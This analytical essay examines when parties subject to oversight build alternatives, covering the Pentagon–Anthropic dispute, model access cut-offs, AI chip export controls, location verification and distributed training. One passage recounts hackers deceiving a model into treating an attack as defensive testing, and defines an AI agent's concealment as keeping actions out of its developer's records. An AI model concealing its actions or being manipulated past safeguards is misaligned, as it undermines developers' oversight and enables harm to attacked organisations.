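# When oversight gives the overseen party reasons to build around it: AI chips, model access and AI agents

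## What oversight costs the overseen party, and when leaving pays

In early 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude was the only one on the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in February the government told its agencies to stop using the company's services. By May the Pentagon had made deals with eight AI developers. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary for research, promised the Pentagon would not depend on one vendor again.

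Many users of AI chips and models are subject to someone else who can watch, limit or end what they do. That gives them a reason to look for alternatives beyond that person's reach. Whether the reason is strong enough to act on depends largely on cost. The *overseer* is the party that can watch, restrict or stop an activity, and the *overseen party* is the one whose activity it is. The overseen party's *outside option* is the best thing it can do without the overseer's consent.

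The Pentagon had poor alternatives in February. Three rival models ran only on its unclassified systems, and Michael told CBS News that no company would take out software in use "until we have an alternative." "Overseer" and "overseen party" describe what each party does, regardless of rank. Here a company oversaw a military because the company set the conditions of use. Four months later, the US government was overseeing Anthropic.

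### Powers and responses

Overseers can have the power to watch, to cut off or to disable, and many have only one of these powers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers (*API-only access*) can log customers' requests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. The comparable power over chips is *location verification*, which reports roughly where a chip is but cannot turn it off.

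*Revocable access* is access that a supplier, or the supplier's government, can end at will. The coding tool Windsurf had revocable access to Claude. In its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf told users that Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models, with less than a week's notice. This came just after news that OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI and also pointed to limited computing resources, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025). Governments cut off access through *export controls*, rules that forbid supplying a technology to certain foreign users or require a licence for it.

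Disabling goes further, because it affects something the user already has. People usually call the means of doing this a *kill switch*, though they also use the term loosely for a government's power to order a cut-off. Pentagon lawyers argued in court that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" before or during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied that it has no view of a model and no kill switch for it once the Pentagon deploys it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

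Woodward and Rogoyski borrow a related distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied states at the hub of a financial or communications network. Such a state can monitor the traffic (the "panopticon" effect) or shut others out (the "chokepoint" effect). For the overseen party, monitoring is a steady burden, while the power to cut off or disable may do no harm for years and then suddenly do a great deal.

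The overseen party can comply, conceal what it is doing, or switch to a substitute. Complying can require drastic steps. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had to disable both for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

*Concealment* means continuing an activity while hiding it from the overseer. The hackers of September 2025 kept using a strong model by deceiving it into treating their attack as defensive security testing. When the overseen party is an *AI agent*, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, concealment means keeping an action out of the record that its developer reads.

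*Substitution* is building or adopting an alternative that the overseer does not control. Cursor, another coding tool, relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with both companies. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported that Cursor built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese *open-weight model*. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

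### The decision rule

Suppose the overseen party looks one year ahead and counts everything in money. It does better to leave when

**qL + m > C + d + s**

The left side is what the overseen party expects to lose each year by staying, where q is the chance of a cut-off within the year, L is the loss if it happens, and m is the burden of being watched (paperwork, delay, business secrets in another firm's logs). The right side is what the party loses by leaving. C is how much more the alternative costs per year than the party pays now, d is the value the party loses because the alternative is worse, and s is the expected penalty for leaving, which is the chance of punishment times its size.

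The figures below are invented and describe a firm that rents a model it does not control. All except q are in millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | q | L | m | C | d | s | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 100 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 12 | Stay |
| Cut-off more likely | 20% | 100 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 21 | 12 | Leave |
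| Alternative cheaper and better | 5% | 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Leave |

With the starting figures, leaving becomes cheaper for the firm once the risk q passes 11%. At 11%, staying costs $12m (11% of $100m, plus the $1m burden of being watched), the same as leaving. At a 5% risk, the firm would leave only if being watched cost it more than $7m a year, seven times the assumed burden. At a 20% risk, an expected penalty of more than $9m for leaving would make staying cheaper again.

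The same inequality applies to concealment, with different values. Someone who hides keeps the same product, so C shrinks to the cost of the disguise and d is close to zero. The result then depends almost entirely on s, the chance of discovery and what follows it. The risk of a cut-off also remains, and discovery may well cause one.

In real cases q is the hardest term to determine, and the overseen party acts on its own estimate, right or wrong. Nobody has shown that Anthropic could have disabled Claude inside a classified system. Yet *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court backed the Pentagon by two votes to one in September 2026, with the majority finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the model's design. (A judge in California had found in a separate case that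 the Pentagon illegally punished the company for its criticism.) The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, went further in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a vendor's ability to withhold technology can be a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. That argument correctly implies that q is above zero for anyone with a supplier, but it doesn't establish whether q is 1% or 20%.

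The International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes in The Hague, also acted on an estimate. The US sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor in early 2025, and he then lost his email account. Many blamed Microsoft, which denies responsibility, according to TechRadar's *The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software*. By September 2026 the court had replaced Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German product, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). Two weeks later, in October, Washington sanctioned the court itself. Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026) describes an order that cuts the court off from American technology companies and gives them six months to end their business with it. But Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) mentions an exemption for information technology services. If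 the exemption holds, the court left Microsoft in anticipation of a software cut-off that the order did not impose.

L depends on how much warning the user gets and how prepared it is. Windsurf had less than a week, but it had some Claude capacity from other providers and could steer users to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at three quarters of the normal rate. Such preparation lowers L even if the user never leaves. The court paid its staff months in advance and found stopgaps for banking and health insurance, which its deputy prosecutor described as a buffer. The Pentagon is also spreading its risk. Defense One quoted Rand Waldron of Oracle, one of the Pentagon's cloud suppliers, as saying that officials want to replace Anthropic "with four model providers."

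Michael's account of the Pentagon's difficulty is mostly about C. He said that connecting to classified systems takes a lot of work and that he could not simply turn on a few other models. For a customer who changes supplier lawfully, s is zero, and a third party can push it below zero. For example, the European Union has a "blocking statute" that could stop European companies from complying with American sanctions, in which case the companies that complied would be penalized.

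One important simplification in the rule is that it treats a 5% chance of losing $100m as equal to a certain loss of $5m. An army or a court may weigh the two differently. A party that especially fears a rare, large loss will leave sooner than the rule implies.

### Telling provoked exit from exit that would have happened anyway

In the last row of the table, the risk of a cut-off and the burden of monitoring are the same as at the start, and the firm leaves because a cheaper and better product came out. An outsider sees only that the customer left, as in the row above, so a departure alone does not show that the overseer's control caused it.

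A sharper test of whether control explains an exit is to set q and m to zero, as if the overseer had no powers. The firm then leaves only if C + d + s is below zero, meaning the alternative is the better bargain on its merits and the firm would have left anyway. If C + d + s is above zero but below qL + m, the firm would have stayed with a supplier that had no hold over it, so control is part of the explanation. A *tightening* of control may still have played no part. In the last row leaving costs 5, so the firm would not have left without some control in place, but the change that led it to leave was in the price.

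Cursor's case is hard to place on this scale. It depended on suppliers who were also its rivals, which is a reason to leave. But its own model scored 61.3 on the company's internal benchmark, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9. It also cost a small fraction of Opus's price of $25 per million output tokens (word fragments). On those figures, Cursor might have built it even if it had fully trusted its suppliers. Europeans interested in Chinese open-weight models also have more than one motive. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, observes that these models perform comparably to American ones, cost much less to run and offer independence from Washington. The Pentagon's motives are mixed too, since Waldron expects different models to suit different tasks and thinks the department may want to change model again within six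 months.

Spending that makes sense only as protection is better evidence that a control caused a change. The International Criminal Court paid salaries months early, which saved it no money, so the early payment is a stronger sign that sanctions drove its preparations than its change of software is. A user who pays more for a worse product gives similar evidence. It also helps to compare users who faced the control with users who didn't. If both groups moved to the alternative at the same rate, the control probably did little.

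### Why relaxing the control may not bring the user back

Part of C can't be recovered once spent. Suppose that of the $8m a year in the example, $7m is the yearly share of the cost of building the alternative and only $1m is the cost of running it. The firm leaves when q rises to 20%. The overseer then relents and q falls back to 5%, the level at which the firm was once content to stay. Going back would cost the firm $6m a year, as before. The firm stays outside because, with the alternative already paid for, that now costs $5m a year ($1m in running costs plus $4m in lost quality).

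On these figures, the firm leaves when q rises above 11% and returns only when q drops below 4%. Between those values, whether it stays or leaves depends on its history. The gap is wider when most of the cost lies in building the alternative than when the firm rents it. Windsurf had mostly rented, and by mid-July 2025, about six weeks after the cut-off, it was again offering its paying users direct access to a Claude model. Cursor has sunk far more into its substitute. It says that 85% of the computing power used for a later version of its model went into additional training beyond the open base.

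An overseer may also use a power less but keep it, in which case q may hardly fall. The US stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski say this possibility drove Europe, Russia and China to pay for their own navigation systems.

### What the overseer loses

When a user leaves, the overseer loses its leverage and its view of the activity. Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers were using Anthropic's product. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have had logs to read or an account to close. Such models can still do harm. In July 2026, British and American government testers had one of them, Kimi K3, attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it got all the way through in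 one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

The overseer loses leverage when a customer leaves, because a threat to cut off supply has no force against someone who no longer needs it. The customer's money also goes to the rival product, which can make leaving easier for the next customer. According to Reiners, American officials reasoned this way when they relaxed controls on Nvidia's chips in 2025, arguing that restricting China's supply would give the market to Huawei, its domestic supplier.

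People who study these controls disagree about which terms of the inequality matter most. Some hold that control drives the overseen party away, because everyone who hears of a cut-off raises their estimate of q, and each cut-off sends money into alternatives, which lowers C. Others hold that control lasts, because the alternatives are expensive and inferior and the overseer can usually see who is leaving and punish them. Still others think the outcome depends on how oversight is carried out, and that an overseer who gives notice, publishes its criteria and guarantees access can keep q and m low enough for most users to stay.

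## The view that control drives the overseen party away

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips. He thinks the US loses more than it gains by keeping those chips from China. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that largely agrees with him, set out his argument in May 2026. In his view, China can use its other advantages, such as cheap energy, to build up computing power without the best chips, so the controls fail to stop Chinese AI while American companies lose the revenue that pays for their research. Huang called the policy a "loser" mentality and the comparison of chips to nuclear bombs "lousy".

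Critics of export controls describe a chain of events that begins when the other side can see the control. Chinese developers built their software around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and had little reason to worry about relying on it until Washington began to restrict chips. Their dependence then became a risk to manage, even where supplies continued. Castro (2026) writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that companies can't build billion-dollar businesses around "technologies that may disappear with the next regulatory change". Even firms that have lost nothing so far raise their estimate of q, the chance of a cut-off.

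Customers who can't buy from Nvidia, or no longer want to rely on it, turn to Huawei, and Castro says Huawei has used this protected demand to expand its research and production. As Huawei's chips improve, the next customer gives up less by switching. Beijing has also required, since December 2025, that Chinese chip factories seeking approval for new capacity buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to the Internet Governance Project. Those factories now risk a penalty for staying with foreign suppliers, so the decision rule's assumption that leaving carries the penalty no longer holds for them. Once customers have switched, the overseer has lost the sales and can no longer see the activity, because Nvidia's tools for locating its own chips don't work on Huawei's.

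The Internet Governance Project cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls took $158bn off the market value of the American companies affected and $18bn off that of the Chinese targets. The estimate gives some idea of what the controls cost, but it doesn't show that customers chose to leave, because the law forbade them to buy. What happens when the overseer relents is better evidence. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review chip licences for China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Castro says that Chinese industry associations and government agencies have often opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington eased its restrictions. Nvidia has since stopped selling its H200 chip to China under licence, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. That fits Castro's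 account, although politics in Washington could explain it too.

Chinese companies have behaved differently from Chinese officials. By March 2026 ByteDance, which created TikTok, was working with a cloud company in Malaysia on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, costing more than $2.5bn. The Internet Governance Project counts this among China's ways of reducing its dependence, but a company that uses Nvidia's chips abroad still depends on them. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in November, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad because they feared that Washington would block such rentals. For them, a higher q was a reason to get the American product while they could.

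The view describes the Chinese state better than it describes Chinese firms. Firms compare products and prices, while the state also considers what the whole country would lose if access were cut off, and it can change the firms' calculation by decree.

The case for open-weight models rests on similar reasoning. A provider can withdraw an API-only model, but it can't take back parameters that a user has already downloaded. It can still decline to release the next version, so the user stays independent only until the downloaded model becomes outdated. Castro points out that in the year after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, users downloaded new Chinese models more than new models from any other country. As with Cursor, though, price and quality could account for much of that, and we can't tell from download counts why users chose these models.

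### The dispute over controls inside chips

Export controls apply at the border. In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where advanced AI chips are after export, to catch smuggling. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended location verification, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. Supporters hoped better tracking would let the US sell chips more freely. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) includes a finding that security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partners.

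At the end of July 2025, China's cyber regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to fit within American export limits. According to a press report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips have "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". A *backdoor* is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security.

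The regulator attributed the claim to these unnamed experts, not to any test of its own. The Chip Security Act was then a two-month-old proposal that concerned location, but the regulator was accusing Nvidia of having already built in both tracking and a means of shutdown. Outsiders can't easily tell whether its officials believed this or found it useful. Either way, Chinese buyers had now heard from their own government that q was high, which could affect their choices even if the H20 had no tracking or shutdown feature.

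Nvidia answered in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He addressed people who wanted kill switches in GPUs (the chips most AI runs on) and people who suspected they were already there. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," he wrote. His main argument was that hackers can find and use a switch meant for someone else, and that the same GPUs run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. He cited the Clipper chip, a failed American scheme of the 1990s for encryption with built-in government access. He also thought such switches would destroy trust in American technology, and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

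Reber made one exception, for phone features such as "find my phone" and remote wiping. He held that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

His argument is strong against a power to disable chips, but much weaker against a check that only reports their location. A hacker who broke into such a system would learn roughly where a data centre is but could not stop a CT scanner.

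The bill's supporters stressed this difference. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply from an AI safety advocacy group, quotes the bill's text, under which the act must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The group describes a software update that would time signals to the chip without accessing the user's data or affecting how the chip works. Companies would hold the location data and would tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also argues, against Nvidia, that Reber's exception covers this software because the chip's owner would control it.

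CAIS Action Fund overstates the case when it says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The sentence it quotes only rules out reading the act as *requiring* them. A chipmaker could still install one, and a later law could still require it.

It also accepts much of Huang's argument, including that broad restrictions give other countries a reason to invest in Chinese technology. But it argues that location checks would reduce the damage, because a government that can see where chips go has less need to ban sales to whole regions. In the terms of the decision rule, buyers would accept a slightly higher m, the burden of being watched, in return for a lower q.

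### What signal delay can and cannot show

A location check of this kind relies on the fact that signals have a maximum speed, about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server times the round trip. If that takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

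**200 km × t ÷ 2**

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 400 kilometres, so it could be in Singapore or southern Malaysia. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further.

A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delay. The operator can delay an answer to make the chip look further away than it is, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check is therefore good at confirming that a chip is where it should be, but poor at showing that it isn't. A chip that never answers could be in China, in a warehouse or in a secure building with no outside connection.

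CAIS Action Fund puts the precision at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for an estimate of about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The article adds that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. The check locates whatever holds the secret key, so someone who extracted the key could do this by having another machine answer from Singapore.

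The location check also can't show who is using a chip. The chips in ByteDance's Malaysian project could pass every check while doing work for a Chinese company. The Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026 to deal with that problem.

### Can a buyer verify that a chip only reports?

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The tool judges location partly from signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It is free, and Nvidia has published its code, so buyers can read it. They can also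 record what the program sends over the network, or disconnect a chip and see whether it keeps working. If it does, the chip doesn't need regular permission from outside, at least for as long as the test lasts.

The buyer can verify quite a lot about the reporting program today, but not that the chip will only ever report. The published code covers the monitoring program but not the circuits and built-in software underneath. Tests show only how a chip behaved under the conditions tried, so they could miss a hidden shutdown function that responds to a command nobody has sent yet. CAIS Action Fund presents the fact that the location check needs only a software update as reassurance, but a supplier that can add a location check by update can probably add other functions the same way.

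The bill would also accept on-site audits for data centres with no outside connection. This is the crudest method, but it best addresses the buyer's main worry, a remote link that would let someone in Washington switch off the chips. An inspector counts the chips in person, so they never have to receive a signal. An audit can't rule out a timer built in at the factory.

A sceptical buyer would also consider what rules might follow. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would require location verification within 180 days and then give the Commerce Department a year to study further mechanisms, including "workload verification", which would check what a chip is computing. The department could make such mechanisms compulsory within two years of the study. That is hard to reconcile with CAIS Action Fund's assurance that the act is about where chips are and not what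 they compute. Newsroom America reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review he plans a stricter one for the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which the system would verify before the chip could connect. A government that could refuse or withdraw such a licence would have something close to a kill switch.

The supporters are right that their bill calls for monitoring chips, not disabling them, so Reber's parking brake is a poor analogy. Their reply doesn't fully resolve the buyer's doubt, because the buyer has to estimate q over the several years a chip is in use and under laws Congress hasn't written yet. But a buyer would have much of that doubt about any complex chip from a foreign supplier, whether or not it reports its location. The bill adds to the doubt, though I would guess only modestly for buyers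 outside China.

Some of the companies subject to oversight seem to think the trade is worthwhile. Under the November rules, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm that supplies customers in the region. He called the rules "another hurdle", but said that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helps to win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". One reseller is weak evidence, and his customers might feel differently, but he responds as the bill's supporters predict, accepting monitoring because it makes supply more secure.

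### Where the bill and Nvidia stand in late 2026

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The bill gained momentum in November after reports of a relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later.

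On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the bills needed to join the package. This version of the act would have the Commerce Department require that advanced AI chips sent overseas be either tracked by location or checked through inventories. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. With that ban in place, location checks would fall mainly on lawful buyers in other countries, and China would be cut off regardless of what the checks found.

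Three days before Scott's decision, Nvidia also announced that Fleet Intelligence would become compulsory for *neoclouds* (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and customers can use it to prove their chips' location in US government audits. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. For these customers the software is no longer one of the "optional" features that Reber defended, but it still isn't a kill switch. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang as telling the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

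Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in all this. Even after telling investors to expect nothing from China, it made $2.4bn there in one quarter from less advanced chips. Its record on the technical questions is also awkward. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. (There is money on the other side too: the Internet Governance Project, citing Reuters, names the American memory-chip maker Micron as a driving force behind the third bill in the package, which restricts chipmaking equipment.)

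That is a good reason to discount what Nvidia says about matters only it can check, such as what is in its chips and what would be hard to build. But outsiders can check the claim that controls push China towards its own suppliers by looking at what Chinese buyers and officials do. Even Nvidia's opponents accept part of that claim. In a document that otherwise attacks Nvidia's position, CAIS Action Fund writes, "Each restriction accelerates China's efforts to build indigenous capacity."

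Huang's policy also requires China to remain dependent if the US keeps selling. A government already set on having its own chips might buy Nvidia's for as long as it could while building up Huawei. Huawei would then have fewer captive customers, which supports Huang's argument, but Chinese developers would also have more computing power in the meantime.

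## The view that control holds because leaving is costly and visible

Defenders of the chip controls worry most about that extra computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025, after the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. He thinks Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia and calls this "evidence that the controls are working".

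People who hold this view can accept that a cut-off gives the other side a reason to leave, but they doubt that it can do so soon. In the decision rule, the alternative costs so much more (C) and works so much worse (d) that leaving isn't worthwhile even when the risk of a cut-off is high. A large alternative is also hard to hide, which raises the expected penalty (s).

They also doubt that the controls created China's wish for independence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which makes the general case for governing AI through its chips, cites analysts who point out that China was working towards its own chip supply long before the US banned sales of the best AI chips to it in October 2022. That is probably right, but some of the earlier effort may have been a response to a control, since the US had already restricted Huawei's American suppliers in 2019.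 A government can also want independence for years without giving up much for it. China's rule that chip factories buy half their new equipment at home dates from December 2025, so the controls may have changed how much China will give up for independence even if they didn't create the wish.

McGuire considers China's refusal of the H20, Nvidia's weaker export chip, "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The end of licensed sales of the stronger H200 to China fits that explanation poorly, unless American politics caused it.

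### Why chips are easier to control than code

Anyone who wants to use an AI chip must own it or rent it, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. *Computing Power* calls this *excludability*. Data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack it once they are public, because people can easily copy files. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

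Chips are also *quantifiable*. An inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. They are *detectable* in large numbers. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling. The research group Epoch AI tracks 96 of the largest AI sites, built or under construction, and anyone can find them on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

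The last property is a *concentrated supply chain*. Nvidia has had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. In 2020 Taiwan's TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines TSMC depends on. This may be the most useful property for an overseer, who can count chips as they leave the factory rather than rely on buyers to report them, much as a tax authority gets wage figures from employers.

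*Computing Power* also describes the limits. Satellite images don't show which model a data centre is training, or whether it is training one at all. Someone could hide chips underground or inside another industrial site, although as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

### How large a leading training run is

Take a training run of 10²⁷ operations. That is about twice the size of the run for xAI's Grok 4, the largest to date when Epoch AI estimated it in 2025. Suppose that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips is the total work divided by what one chip does in that time:

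**10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips**

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including supporting equipment, the chips draw about 400 MW. That would supply some 320,000 households, by the conversion used in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The largest data centres in December 2025 held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). So anyone who trained this model secretly in one place would have to hide one of the biggest computing sites in the world.

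Suppose researchers find a method that gets the same result with a third of the operations. The table shows the effect of one such gain and of further gains of the same size.

| | Operations | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| One threefold gain | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 135 MW |
| Two | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Three | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 15 MW |

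After the first gain, the run still needs a very large site. *Computing Power* cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 MW existed in 2023. After the second gain, the run fits in a smaller data centre, and an overseer would have many more of those to check.

Better chips have a similar effect. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that the chips' speed at a common type of AI arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years, while their power consumption doubles only about every 15 years. A run of fixed size therefore needs fewer chips and less electricity each year even if nobody improves the algorithms.

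Efficiency gains do little to weaken a control meant to keep a rival behind, because the leader can use the same method on 290,000 chips and train a better model. But they do weaken a control meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's reach, because that ability becomes easier to develop unseen every year.

The second aim is closer to that of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction on its present course. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and leading developers need thousands of them. But they would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and by the formula above, a run of that size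 needs only about 290 chips. Their plan therefore relies on tracking and inspecting chips, since the buildings alone would reveal little.

### Why delay might be enough

McGuire argues that the controls can succeed without denying China good chips forever. He says the compute used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer whose supply is two years behind has about an eighteenth of the compute the leaders use. In his most generous estimate, Huawei makes 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

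Stricter controls cause a longer delay. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent changes to the American rules could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. At the pace of progress they measure, the larger gap corresponds to a delay of roughly six and a half years and the smaller one to about two and a half.

Critics such as Huang reply that controls also make China independent of American chips sooner. Both sides can be right. Suppose, with invented dates, that China would have had competitive chips by 2035 if it could buy freely, and that the controls bring this forward to 2031. The US then loses its leverage four years early, but China has been short of chips for the nine years from 2022. Defenders of the controls have to believe that the nine years of shortage matter more than the four years of lost leverage, which is easier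 if they expect the most important advances in AI to come soon.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from chips to models. McGuire says the best American chips were about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones in late 2025. Yet Scher and colleagues estimated around the same time that if only the US stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is a small lead after three years of controls.

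McGuire could answer that it would otherwise have been even smaller. He thinks China matches or surpasses the US in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. This is reasonable, but nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with all the chips they wanted.

MIRI's researchers want delay for a different reason. They want the US and China both to stop short of superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. A lead of a few years over China would not achieve that, and they need control over chips for much longer than McGuire does.

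### Training across many sites

The example above assumed a single site, but developers can also train copies of a model in several places and combine the results at intervals. Kryś and colleagues call this *distributed* training when one organisation coordinates it, and *decentralised* training when volunteers or small firms contribute chips with nobody in charge.

Large companies already spread training across distant sites to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites linked by 4,800 km of fibre, and finds that the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link AI clusters across regions. Google DeepMind has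 trained a small, 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections not much better than ordinary ones, according to Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*.

These projects are visible. Each of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's plan would use at least 300 MW, so all of them would be visible by satellite. But rules that treat a cluster as one building don't work well for projects spread across several sites. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required companies to report large clusters only if they were in a single data centre.

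Decentralised training would be harder to oversee, because no single company could switch it off. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading models, and at those rates would catch up in five and a half years. If both rates have held since, the leading models now use about 250 times as much compute. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at the largest scale but doubts that decentralised networks will gather enough chips this decade.

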